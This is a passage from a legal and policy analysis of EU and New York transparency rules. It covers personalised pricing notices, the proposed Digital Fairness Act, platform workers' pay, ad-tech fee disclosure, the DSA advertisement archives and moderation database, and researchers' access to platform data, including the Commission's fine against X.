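If Instacart's account is right, its tests were neither personalised nor dynamic, because the software used no facts about the shopper and the price did not follow demand. A shopper charged \$4.79 for eggs offered to others at \$3.99 would probably have had no right to a notice under the EU directive or New York's Act, since both depend on the use of personal data or an automated decision about the person. Hundreds of people uncovered the practice by comparing screens, and public pressure, not a disclosure law, ended it.

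### Whether a label helps a shopper

Experiments offer little support for relying on a notice alone. The OECD tested several notices about personalised pricing in a laboratory study in Ireland and Chile, *The Effects of Online Disclosure about Personalised Pricing on Consumers* (2021). Participants shopped on mock websites, some of which displayed a notice. The notices did little to help them recognise or understand personalised pricing and had no significant effect on what they bought.

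In *Dynamic Pricing and Consumer Fairness Perceptions* (2006), Haws and Bearden gave participants written scenarios in which a price differed between customers, between shops or over time. Participants judged a price least fair when another customer had paid less. Each scenario included another price for comparison, which neither the EU notice nor the New York label does. People may also react more strongly to a written scenario than they would in a real shop.

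One difficulty is that a personalised price can be a discount. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Dubé and Misra ran pricing experiments at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site whose customers are employers. They estimated that more than 60% of customers would pay less under personalised prices than under the most profitable uniform price, but that total consumer surplus, the difference between what purchases are worth to customers and what they pay, would fall by 23%. It would fall because the other customers' losses would outweigh the majority's small gains.

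A label saying that a price was personalised would be the same for customers charged more and customers charged less. Someone booking a hotel room who takes the label as a warning and leaves may be giving up a discount. If they think a surcharge and a discount are equally likely, the label gives them no reason to expect a worse price than they did before seeing it. They could look for the same room on another site, but they could have done that without the label.

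A comparison price, such as "Other shoppers are paying €120 for this room", would show B that €132 includes a surcharge. Sellers already volunteer this information when it makes them look good, by advertising personal discounts, and by Grossman's reasoning shoppers should grow suspicious of a personalised price shown without a comparison. But shoppers can do this only if they know that the seller personalises its prices, which is probably the best argument for requiring at least a label.

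The comparison would need a strict definition. Otherwise, a site could raise its official price to €150 and present €132 as a discount. EU law already addresses a similar trick in ordinary sales by requiring shops that announce a price cut to state their lowest price from the previous 30 days. Lawmakers could require a similar benchmark for personalised prices, such as the median price that buyers paid for the same product that day. This benchmark would work less well for products that few people buy, and B would still not know whether another site had a cheaper room.

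A label can do some good even if nobody reads it, because a retailer may give up personalised pricing to avoid displaying it. Wish's decision to stop personalising prices is consistent with this, although Wish was also under scrutiny from a regulator at the time.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a partial ban on personalised pricing in its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling, with a regulation that applies directly in all member states. It would also cover manipulative design, influencer marketing and addictive features. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it.

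Article 13 would forbid personalised pricing based on profiling if it is "reasonably likely to cause harm" and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to process extra personal data to find out whether a consumer is either. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) concludes that these conditions make the ban narrower than the headlines suggest. Personalised prices would remain legal for most adults.

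Under the knowledge test, a trader that avoids learning its customers' ages is safer than one that asks. But a trader also learns about its customers by profiling them. The *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, mentions commercial profiles with labels such as "fragile senior". A trader that used such a label to set a price would find it hard to deny knowing that the customer was vulnerable. BEUC had asked for a broader rule that would prevent pricing based on tracking or profiling, subject to exceptions.

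Much would also depend on who counts as vulnerable. The proposal refers to disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that online vulnerability comes and goes with money trouble, exhaustion or loneliness, and that companies can detect these states and adapt to them. A traveller who has just missed the last train home may pay far more than usual for a room, but their judgement is not obviously impaired, so Article 13 might not stop a site from charging them more than anyone else.

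The proposed Digital Fairness Act relies on disclosure to address dynamic pricing. Companies that run virtual queues for cultural and sporting events would have to show the current price in real time and the highest possible price (Kitson, 2026, *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*). When tickets for Oasis's reunion concerts went on sale in Britain in 2024, fans queued online for hours, then had minutes to decide whether to pay far more than they had expected. The UK's competition authority found no sign that an algorithm had set the prices. Ticketmaster had sold cheaper standing tickets first and released more expensive ones when those ran out. Seeing the highest possible price would have helped fans however the prices were set, because they could have used it to decide whether to join the queue.

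| Rule | The €12 that only B pays | The €20 that everyone pays |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Rights Directive | Notice that the trader personalised the price | No notice |
| New York's Act | Prescribed label at or near the price | No label |
| Digital Fairness Act proposal | Ban if harmful and the trader knows that B is a minor or vulnerable | For queues at cultural and sporting events, the current and highest price |

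The proposal would also require traders to show the real-money price of items that games and apps price in a virtual currency. Any breach of the new rules would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine companies other than small and medium-sized firms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover (Buza and Galdino de Magalhães Santos, 2026, in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

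According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year. That total includes the value of lost time and covers practices from subscription traps to fake countdowns, so it does not show how much harm the pricing rules alone would prevent.

### How platforms set pay

A ride-hailing app sets a fare for the passenger and a payment for the driver, and keeps the difference. If it takes a fixed 25%, a driver who knows that the passenger paid £20 can work out that the payment should be £15. Once the app calculates the two amounts separately, the driver can no longer use the fare to check the payment.

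Uber moved to variable pay and prices in the UK in 2023. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns and colleagues (2025) worked with drivers and trade union organisers to measure the effect. UK data protection law lets people obtain a copy of the data a company holds about them, and 258 drivers used it to request their records from Uber. The records covered 1.5 million trips over several years, both before and after the change.

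After the change, average pay fell from more than £22 an hour to just over £19, after inflation but before costs such as fuel. These hourly figures count the time drivers spent waiting for work, which increased. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half. Pay also became harder to predict and more unequal between drivers. Uber said it did not recognise the figures.

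The drivers volunteered, so they may not represent all Uber drivers in the UK. The study compares two periods without a group that kept the old system, so a rise in the number of drivers could explain some of the extra waiting. The evidence that Uber's share changed, which no passenger or single driver could have discovered from the app, is firmer because it comes from comparing the fare and the payment for each trip.

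The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers drivers and others who work through digital platforms, including the self-employed. Platforms must tell them in writing, by their first working day, which automated systems monitor them or make decisions that significantly affect them. The directive expressly includes the pricing of individual jobs among these decisions.

Platforms must also disclose what data the systems use, the main parameters and their relative importance, and how a worker's own behaviour affects the outcome. This resembles the DSA's duty to explain a feed, and a platform could meet it with equally vague language. The directive adds three things that users of a feed do not get:

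- Workers' representatives receive a fuller account. They can bring in an expert, and the platform has to pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country.
- A worker can ask for an explanation of an individual decision, such as why a job paid £7 rather than £9.
- Every two years the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, with their representatives involved, and give them the results.

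Under the GDPR, Dutch courts had already ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to explain some automated decisions, but only after drivers sued.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Workers generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline has to wait for the national law. The Commission normally sends formal letters to late governments within about two months of such a deadline, and these will provide the first official list of late countries. Spain has had part of the system in place since 2021, when companies there became required to tell works councils about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions, including pay. The directive does not apply in the UK, where Binns and colleagues did their study.

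### What advertisers pay and publishers receive

Advertisers and publishers have the strongest right to price information. When a reader opens a news page, software auctions the advertising space in a fraction of a second. The advertiser's money passes through several intermediaries, and what remains goes to the publisher. The advertiser knows what it paid and the publisher knows what it received, but an intermediary that deals with both may be the only party that knows the difference.

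A 2020 study by the accountants PwC for ISBA, the British advertisers' association, shows how hard that difference was to trace. Although 15 large advertisers and 12 publishers cooperated, PwC could match only 31 million of 267 million advertisements from one end of the chain to the other. Publishers received 51% of what the advertisers spent, and PwC could not attribute another 15% to any company. When PwC repeated the study two years later, the unattributed share had fallen to 3%, after the industry had agreed on better ways of sharing data.

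The Digital Markets Act made this kind of sharing a legal duty for the most powerful platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The duty covers the advertising services of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta. Under Article 5(9), an advertiser can ask for free daily figures on the price and fees it paid for each advertisement, what the publisher received, and the measures used to calculate both. Article 5(10) gives publishers a matching right. Article 6(8) lets advertisers and publishers use the gatekeeper's tools for measuring performance and obtain the data they need to check the results independently, such as whether an advertisement appeared where the gatekeeper reported it.

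The intermediary needs an advertiser's consent to show a publisher what the advertiser paid, and a publisher's consent to show an advertiser what the publisher received. If an advertiser refuses, the publisher gets only the average price that the advertiser paid that day. For example, if the advertiser pays €10 for one placement and €6 for another on the same day, and the publisher receives €6 for each, the publisher sees an average price of €8. It can calculate that the intermediary kept 25% overall, but it cannot see that the intermediary kept 40% of the first payment and nothing from the second.

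## Public archives of advertisements and moderation decisions

The Digital Markets Act lets advertisers and publishers see what happened to their own money, while the DSA opens two other sets of records to everyone. Very large platforms must keep a public archive of the advertisements they show. All but the smallest online platforms must also send the Commission their reasons whenever they remove or restrict something a user has posted. Outsiders can sometimes show that a specific entry in these archives is false, which is harder to do with a vague account of a ranking. However, the platforms write the entries themselves, and this has mattered a great deal in the first years of both archives.

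### What an advertisement archive must contain

Article 39, in the Council of the European Union's text of the DSA, requires very large platforms and search engines to record for each advertisement:

- its content, including the product or brand and the subject matter
- the person or company it promotes, and who paid for it if that was someone else
- the period during which it ran
- whether the advertiser aimed it at particular groups, and the main criteria for including or excluding people
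- how many people it reached, with figures by member state for any targeted groups.

The archive must also include posts that users have declared to be commercial, such as an influencer's sponsored video. Article 39 does not require platforms to disclose what an advertisement cost, so the archive shows whom a political party tried to reach but not how much it spent.

Anyone must be able to search the archive by several criteria at once, on a web page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request the data directly. Each entry stays up while the advertisement runs and for a year after it last appears, so a researcher comparing two elections four years apart has to save copies of the earlier entries before they expire.

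If a platform removes an advertisement because it seems illegal or breaks the platform's rules, the archive must omit its content, the advertiser and the payer, and give the reasons for the removal instead. This stops the archive from republishing scams, but it also hides the advertisements that fraud investigators most want to see.

Some platforms had archives before the law required them. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the rules on online advertising, considers Article 39 an improvement on those earlier archives. Meta's archive has covered all advertisements shown in the EU since August 2023. Before the 2024 European elections, the research group AI Forensics exposed deceptive advertising on Facebook and Instagram that probably came from Russia. Nobody could have found the same campaign in X's archive without already knowing which accounts to look for.

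### X's archive

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X, contains the most detailed public test of an advertisement archive. X has challenged the decision in court. X's search page required users to enter one advertiser, one member state and a range of dates. Users could not search by an advertisement's content, its payer or the people it targeted. The results came as a spreadsheet file instead of appearing on the page.

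Each search took at least 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even if it found nothing. The user's browser sent a request every two seconds to check whether the file was ready, and X's system released the file only after the hundredth request. When the Commission's technicians sent the requests faster, they got the same files in 15 seconds or less. X attributed the delay to technical constraints, but this test makes that hard to accept. For a campaign that used 40 accounts in all 27 member states, a researcher would need 1,080 searches. Run one after another, they would take 60 hours with the delay and four and a half hours without it.

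Many advertisements were also missing from X's archive. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at a Paris complex systems institute, drew a random sample of 250 from 31,362 advertisements that 151 users in France had seen on X between September 2023 and April 2024. Bouchaud found only 58% of the sample in the archive. A second sample covered 20 large advertisers. One did not appear in the archive at all, and Bouchaud found only 52% of the 11,045 advertisements from the other 19. The main cause seems to be that advertisements disappeared from the archive when X suspended an advertiser's account or the advertiser deleted it.

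X objected that the sample was very limited. Its size is not a serious problem, because a random sample of 250 has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. X's objection to the choice of users was stronger, because 151 people in one country may not have seen a typical selection of advertisements. But the Commission found a similar fault in Germany. On 7 May 2024, X's archive listed more than 260 advertisements from one large advertiser. A search on 13 June for the same period returned none, although some of the advertisements were less than a year old.

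Even when an advertisement was in the archive, X provided only a link to the original post, which the advertiser could edit or delete. The file of users' commercial posts contained at least 161 million rows, with every entry repeated at least 57 times, and was too big for ordinary software to open. The API returned an error message, even to customers who paid \$100 a month. X said it had fixed the bug in July 2024, but the API failed again when the Commission tried it in February 2025.

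X also argued that three search fields are "multiple criteria" and that the European Commission had never issued guidelines on what Article 39 requires. The Commission answered that the archive exists to reveal risks nobody yet knows about, so people must be able to search by the facts the archive must contain. The Commission's reading is more convincing, because a tool that requires an advertiser's name is useful mainly to people who already suspect that advertiser. X's literal reading is not absurd, however, and guidelines would have helped.

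In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve the archive's search tools, speed, content and API. X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an outside audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. It had reason for concern because X's auditors had earlier given the archive a positive opinion, although their own report recorded that they could not get the API to work.

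### TikTok's commitments and tests of other archives

In May 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's archive broke the DSA, after examining internal documents, testing TikTok's tools and interviewing experts, as Lacourt (2025) reports in *European Commission preliminarily findings*. In December, on the day of the X decision, the Commission accepted TikTok's binding commitments to make changes, so TikTok avoided a fine.

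TikTok promised to show each advertisement in full, as it appears in users' feeds, with the web addresses it links to. It will update the archive within 24 hours and add search filters. It will also publish the advertiser's targeting criteria and the gender, age group and country of the people reached, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*. The deadlines range from two to twelve months, so the last fall around December 2026. The commitments bind TikTok for five years, MLex reports in *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026).

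Publishing both the targeting criteria and the audience would let researchers compare what an advertiser asked for with what TikTok's software did. If an advertiser offers a job to all adults in Spain and 80% of the people who see it are men, the advertiser's choices alone do not explain the result.

*Full Disclosure*, an April 2024 report by the Mozilla Foundation and the research company CheckFirst, compared the archives of many large platforms using twelve tests based partly on Article 39 and partly on Mozilla's own guidelines. Most archives returned search results within seconds, but X's took five to ten minutes, even longer than the Commission later measured.

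In one of the tests, Mozilla and CheckFirst looked for ten advertisements the day after a single user had seen them. X did better than in Bouchaud's study and cited the result as proof that its archive was accurate. The two findings are compatible if entries disappear over time, as the German example suggests. A next-day test can show whether a platform adds advertisements to its archive, but checking whether it keeps them there requires another test months later.

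### Statements of reasons and the Transparency Database

When a platform removes a baker's video, Article 17 entitles the baker to a "statement of reasons". The same duty applies if the platform shows the video to fewer people, stops payments for it or suspends the baker's account. The statement must give:

- the restriction and, where relevant, how long and where it applies
- the facts behind the decision, including whether someone had reported the video
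- whether software found the video or made the decision
- the law or the platform rule that the video broke, and why
- how the baker can appeal.

Article 24(5) requires online platforms, except small firms, to send the Commission each statement explaining a moderation decision, without undue delay and without personal data. Platforms do not have to send statements about deceptive bulk advertising. The Commission publishes the statements in its Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023 for very large platforms and has covered the others since February 2024. Anyone can search it online or download each day's entries. Article 24(5) does not specify how long entries must stay in the database, so the daily files are the safer source for long-term research.

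In the database's first 100 days, 16 very large platforms submitted almost 1.5 billion statements. Google Shopping submitted about two thirds of them, while Zalando submitted only nine. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) report these figures in *The DSA Transparency Database* and analyse all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in that period.

### Implausible entries and stock phrases

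Trujillo and colleagues also compared the database with the summary reports on moderation that Article 15 requires platforms to publish. X's entries in the database were very different from what it reported under Article 15.

| | X's entries in the database | X's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024 | 28 August to 20 October 2023 |
| Number of actions | 466,400 | About 2.05 million |
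| Use of automation | None | 36.5% of actions on content, 74.3% of actions on accounts |
| Most common description | "Synthetic media", meaning content such as AI-generated images (99.8%) | Manipulation and spam (95% of actions on accounts) |

Article 17's exemption for deceptive bulk advertising may explain part of the difference in numbers, because X's report consisted mostly of action against spam and manipulation. The exemption cannot explain why X recorded no automation in the database. X's entries also dated every decision to the day the user posted the content, which would be surprising even for a company that relied heavily on software.

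Other platforms had problems too, though X's were the worst. TikTok marked 95% of its removals as automated in the database, but only 45% in its report. The two periods overlapped only slightly, but TikTok's practice seems unlikely to have changed that much within weeks. Facebook and Instagram described fully automated removals in their reports but entered none in the database. Snapchat credited hundreds of reports to "trusted flaggers" before regulators had given anyone that status. It probably used the label because it had its own programme with the same name.

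Such errors make comparisons between platforms risky. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) examined 156 million statements from the first two months and found that TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. TikTok may be stricter, attract more prohibited posts or count decisions differently. X also classified all its decisions as concerning illegal content, while every other platform in the study based more than 99% of its decisions on its own rules.

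The written explanations were often too general to help. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023, including those from shops and app stores. Google Shopping gave the same description of the facts in 99.5% of its statements. For every breach of its rules, Facebook said that the content violated "sections 3.2" of its terms of service. The field for a link to the rule or law was empty 99.9% of the time.

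The Commission's form was partly to blame. Kaushal and colleagues found that it left many fields optional and had no field for the user's right to appeal, although Article 17 requires that information. Trujillo and colleagues point out that the form also had no option for decisions about accounts, so platforms filed suspended accounts under "other" content.

Newer work suggests the generic wording has persisted. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (October 2026), which uses language models to match the database's categories to platforms' rules, reports that most statements cite a breach of the terms and little else. It attributes this to the DSA's standard, "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", which has no benchmark and leaves platforms to decide how much detail is enough. *Record Sufficiency* (November 2026) tested one statement from each of 25 platforms. All 25 disclosed whether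 the decision was automated, but the test could not show whether the disclosures were true.

None of these studies compared the database entries with the notices that users received. A user might get a full explanation while the public entry contains one stock sentence, perhaps because the platform removed personal details. The studies therefore show that the public record is poor, but they are weaker evidence of how well platforms explain their decisions to users.

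### Common templates for reports

Until recently, each platform designed its own summary report. TikTok's first report covered one month and X's covered 54 days, and the two companies sorted their decisions into different categories. In November 2024 the Commission adopted common templates with fixed reporting periods and categories. Platforms had to collect data in the new format from July 2025, and the first reports were due in early 2026. Very large platforms report every six months and others once a year.

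The Commission also aligned the database's categories with the templates. Readers can now compare a platform's report with its database entries for the same months and types of content, so a discrepancy like TikTok's would be much harder to attribute to timing. The reports also include information missing from the database, such as how many users complained, how often the platform reversed its decision and how many moderators work in each EU language.

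A match between the two would still be limited evidence. If a company's internal records wrongly label automated decisions as human ones, the same mistake will appear in both, and the templates will make it look more reliable.

### How outsiders can check the entries

Bouchaud's method works for advertisements because users see them. Researchers can collect advertisements from volunteers' screens and look for them in the archive. The platform cannot know in advance which ones they will check, so it has a reason to keep the whole archive accurate. Fabbri notes that researchers without access to confidential documents could in principle have reproduced most of the Commission's findings against X.

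Moderation decisions are harder to check because the post is usually gone and the public entry does not reproduce it. Researchers could save a large sample of posts and check later which had disappeared, but it would be hard to tell whether the platform had removed a post or its author had deleted it. They could also ask volunteers for the notices they received and look for the matching public entries. This might expose missing entries or entries with less detail than the notices. It would not show whether a person or a program had made the decision, because the platform supplies both the notice and the entry. Someone would have to inspect the platform's internal logs to find that out.

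## Researchers' access to publicly visible data

A researcher tracing how a rumour spread before an election may need a million public posts from X or videos from TikTok. Collecting that many requires an API or scraping, which is using a program to copy what appears on web pages. Platforms used to offer some of this access voluntarily. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter withdrew its free API for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, a year later. Article 40(12) of the DSA now makes access a legal duty for very large platforms. For X, the duty began on 28 August 2023.

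### What Article 40(12) requires

A researcher applies directly to the platform, which decides whether the applicant qualifies. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), the researcher must:

- be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the research
- be able to keep the data secure and protect personal data
- explain why the research needs the data, and for how long
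- use the data solely for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU.

Researchers who qualify are entitled to data that is "publicly accessible" in the platform's online interface. On a social network, this clearly includes the text of public posts, their authors' profiles and the visible counts of likes and views. To get internal records of who saw a post, researchers must instead submit a request through a national regulator under Article 40(4).

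The platform must give access "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible. Article 40(12) sets no deadline in days and does not prescribe a method of access. Most platforms have built a research API, while some send data on request or permit researchers to scrape.

This design leaves the first decision to the company under study, which may have little wish to help someone whose findings could embarrass it.

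### How X handled applications

X had no procedure for researchers to apply for access to publicly visible data between August and November 2023. Researchers could use a free API that returned at most 1,500 posts a month or pay up to \$5,000 a month for a commercial one. They could also write to an email address, but X had not publicised it and approved no requests sent there in that period, as Fabbri reports from the Commission's decision against X. X then introduced an application form but approved nobody before 26 January 2024.

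As of May 2024, X had rejected 95.8% of researchers' applications for data access. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) gives the acceptance rate for that month as 4.7%. The two figures add up to slightly more than 100%, but by either one, X accepted about one application in twenty.

The way X handled applications makes it hard to believe that its acceptance rate was low simply because most applicants were unqualified. X mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time, and gave no indication that they knew the research field. It sometimes took more than a month to reply to applicants but gave them two weeks to answer its questions. It often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another.

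X gave successful applicants up to a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of the monthly limit under Twitter's old academic programme. It sold the same package to anyone for \$5,000 a month, so the disputed data was not secret.

### How the Commission read the article

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for breaching Article 40(12). Because the article is so short, the Commission's reasoning matters to researchers who study any very large platform, though X's court challenge could still overturn it.

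Article 40(12) does not mention price, but the Commission concluded that charging researchers for access restricts it unlawfully, particularly if the platform offers no free alternative. Researchers do not need a university post, which is required only for access to internal data. They can live outside the EU as long as their work helps to explain risks within it. X had said that it rejected applicants from outside the EU on data protection grounds. The Commission replied that X is responsible for making any transfer of personal data out of the EU lawful.

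Marsh and Seiling illustrate the dispute over systemic risk with the example of a researcher in the United States who studies attempts to manipulate elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. Under X's approach, this project would not qualify because the researcher is outside the EU, the project examines how people misuse X instead of how X works, and some of the data is not about the EU.

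The Commission rejected all three grounds. The text of the DSA clearly supports the Commission on the second, because the definition of systemic risk that Peers quotes includes risks from "the use made of their services". On the third, the Commission read "solely" as a limit on what researchers do with the data, so a study may include posts from Brazil or India if the comparison helps to explain what happens in Europe.

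X's terms of service also banned scraping. The Commission decided that a platform cannot use a contract to stop qualified researchers from collecting public data themselves. Researchers do not have to ask first, because waiting for permission could cause undue delay. X can still detect and block a scraper, and the researcher would then have to prove that they qualify before X lets it through. Cautious researchers will probably ask in advance, though they may not if time is short, such as three weeks before an election.

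The European Commission did not find that the six-month limit on access broke the law. In the action plan that the Commission accepted in July 2026, X promised free access, faster screening and an end to the contractual ban on scraping for eligible researchers.

### What the research APIs leave out

Permission to scrape is valuable partly because it lets researchers check the data that platforms supply. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, did this for Instagram and TikTok. They ran an artificial account on each, had it interact mainly with political posts, and saved everything the platform recommended to it. The Instagram account ran from July to November 2024, before and during the US presidential election, and the TikTok account ran in January and February 2025, around the German election.

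The two accounts collected more than 4,000 posts in over 200 hours of swiping. Between March and June 2025, Bekavac and Mayer looked for the same posts in the Meta Content Library and the TikTok Research API, the tools the companies give to approved researchers. The feeds in the test recommend only posts from public accounts, so ordinary users could have seen every post in the sample.

| | Instagram | TikTok |
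|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that researchers could retrieve | About 50% | About 75% |
| Data fields sent to a user's browser with a post | 236 | 186 |
| Data fields available to researchers | 100 (42%) | 32 (17%) |

The 50% figure for Instagram is out of date. It reflects an old Meta rule that gave researchers full data only for accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Under that rule, a video recommended to a million people could be missing from the data because the account that posted it had only 5,000 followers. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. About 89% of the Instagram posts in the sample came from accounts that would pass the 1,000-follower threshold, and 97.5% came from accounts that would pass the 100-follower threshold.

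The gap on TikTok probably has a different cause. By 4 March 2025, 23% of the posts had been deleted, made private or otherwise withdrawn from TikTok, so a tool that returns only posts still online could not have supplied them. Only 54% of the political posts remained, compared with 79% of the others. At least a third of the missing posts had been played more than 100,000 times.

Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether TikTok or the users who posted them had removed the posts. Either way, a study of election manipulation that relies on the API will miss much of what voters saw, and it may miss the worst material most often, because moderators look for it.

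New videos can take 48 hours to reach TikTok's API, and posts from new accounts can take four days to reach Meta's library, so posts deleted before then never enter the data. Live streams are missing altogether, as are Instagram Stories, which normally disappear after a day. The platforms show all this material to users immediately, so they would struggle to argue that real-time access is technically impossible.

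The figures for data fields are weaker evidence, because the Instagram comparison uses a single post and the TikTok comparison dates from July 2023. Many of the missing fields may also be useless for research. A user's browser receives these fields but does not necessarily display them, so Meta could reasonably argue that they are not accessible "in its online interface". However, some have names suggesting that they record fact-checks, content warnings or limits on how widely a post can spread, which could help researchers see what a platform did about a harmful post.

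Quotas limit how much researchers can do with the posts they find. Meta allows 1,000 queries and 500,000 comments a week. Each of the ten most commented posts in the sample had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments, so a single post could use up the weekly quota. Researchers must also work in a computing environment that the platform controls or approves, submit their results for review before exporting them, and delete posts that are no longer available.

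Other audits found gaps that deletion does not explain. In 2025 AI Forensics searched TikTok's Research API for videos that volunteers had seen on the app. The API returned nothing for about one in eight, including some of TikTok's own videos. Bekavac and Mayer also cite an audit in which the API's engagement figures were often well below those on the app. TikTok acknowledges that view counts in the API can be up to ten days old.

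### The findings against Meta and TikTok

On 24 October 2025, the European Commission said that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may have made it burdensome for researchers to request public data, and that researchers were often left with partial or unreliable data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). These were preliminary findings, a formal statement of suspected breaches that a platform may answer before any decision. Meta denied any breach.

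More than a year later, these findings have not led to a final decision. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta, settling the part of the same case about how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions. The findings on researchers' access remain unresolved, according to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026). TikTok's case also appears to be open, since its December 2025 commitments concerned its advertisement archive. Only AliExpress has settled such a complaint, by making binding commitments on researchers' access, among other matters, in June 2025.

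### Democracy Reporting International v X

Some researchers have gone to court instead of waiting for the Commission. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin-based non-profit that studies elections, has sued X twice in Berlin.

The first case concerned Germany's parliamentary election of 23 February 2025. The Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide data on 6 February, according to Brussels Signal's *Berlin NGOs sue Musk’s X over German election data access* (2025). After a hearing in May, it lifted the order, and X never had to hand over the data. The judges accepted that DRI could rely on the DSA but found that the case was not urgent enough for an emergency order, as heise online's *Data access for researchers* reports. German courts usually expect applicants to act within a month or two of learning of a problem, and DRI had waited too long.

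DRI moved faster before Hungary's election of April 2026. On 5 November 2025 it applied to X for data covering January to June. X refused on 12 December, and DRI sued five days later. A different judge at the same court dismissed the case because X's European company is based in Ireland. On 17 February 2026 Berlin's Higher Regional Court overturned that ruling and ordered X to give DRI access through an API, without quotas, until 30 June. The order covered data from the start of January, so DRI could still collect data for most of the weeks it had lost, except posts that had since disappeared.

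X had argued that only individuals can be researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims. The Higher Regional Court held that organisations can also qualify, even if they have political aims. It also held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right of their own. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, believe that no court had recognised such a right before. They work for DRI and the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which supported the lawsuit.

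Researchers who sue a platform must normally do so where the company is based. For most very large platforms, that is Ireland, where litigation is expensive. EU law makes an exception for torts, which are harmful wrongs other than breaches of contract, and lets the claimant sue where the harm occurs. The judges in the first case had already used this exception, according to their reasoning, which GFF (2025) published in translation. The Higher Regional Court agreed and placed the harm in Berlin, where DRI planned to do the research.

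This reasoning is open to challenge. The main harm the court described was that risks to society would go undetected, and another court might not regard that as damage to a research group in Berlin. Other German courts and courts in other countries do not have to follow the ruling. The Higher Regional Court also declined to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice, because the case was urgent and full proceedings could still follow.

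### Privacy and cost

Meta has a particular reason to be careful with researchers. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz but were friends of someone who had. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and Facebook paid a \$5 billion penalty in 2019 after the FTC's investigation. Given this history, Meta may well worry more about a leak than about frustrating researchers.

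Much of the Facebook data that Aleksandr Kogan collected for Cambridge Analytica came from permissions that let an app see the profiles of its users' friends. Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, covers only data that the public can already see. It excludes researchers with commercial interests and requires applicants to show that they can protect the data. The GDPR still applies to any personal data they collect.

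Privacy is still a problem, because someone with 150 followers may not expect a public remark to end up in a database about political opinion, and someone who deletes a post usually wants it gone. These interests partly support Meta's follower threshold and the rules on deleting data. They also count against Bekavac and Mayer's proposal to give researchers every publicly recommended post, whatever the size of the account and even if the post has since disappeared. A threshold based on views might be a better compromise, because a post that 100,000 people saw was public in practice, however few followers its author had.

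TikTok argues that easing its safeguards would bring the DSA into conflict with the GDPR, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. TikTok's request for clearer rules is fair, but privacy cannot justify every restriction. Bekavac and Mayer point out that search engines and commercial scraping firms obtain richer data than approved researchers do. X's privacy objections were especially weak because it was selling the same posts.

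Free access also costs platforms money, because they have to screen applications, run the API and give up some sales. At X's prices, six months of access would have brought in \$30,000 per researcher, though few research groups could have paid that. According to the European Commission's decision, X argued that it had reasonably balanced access against its own legitimate interests and had good reasons not to allow indiscriminate scraping.

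The concern about scraping has some merit, because scrapers put a load on servers and a platform cannot easily distinguish a sociologist's scraper from one gathering training data for an AI company. A platform can solve much of this problem by approving researchers' internet addresses. The cost of an API is a weaker objection for X, which already runs one for its customers.

### Challenging a refusal

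A researcher whose application fails can complain to a Digital Services Coordinator or to the Commission. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, the Commission does not give opinions on individual cases but uses complaints to look for a pattern of breaches. This can eventually change a platform's behaviour, but it is of little use to the person who complained and can take longer than a doctorate. X approved nobody in 2023, was fined in December 2025 and has until January 2027 to carry out its action plan.

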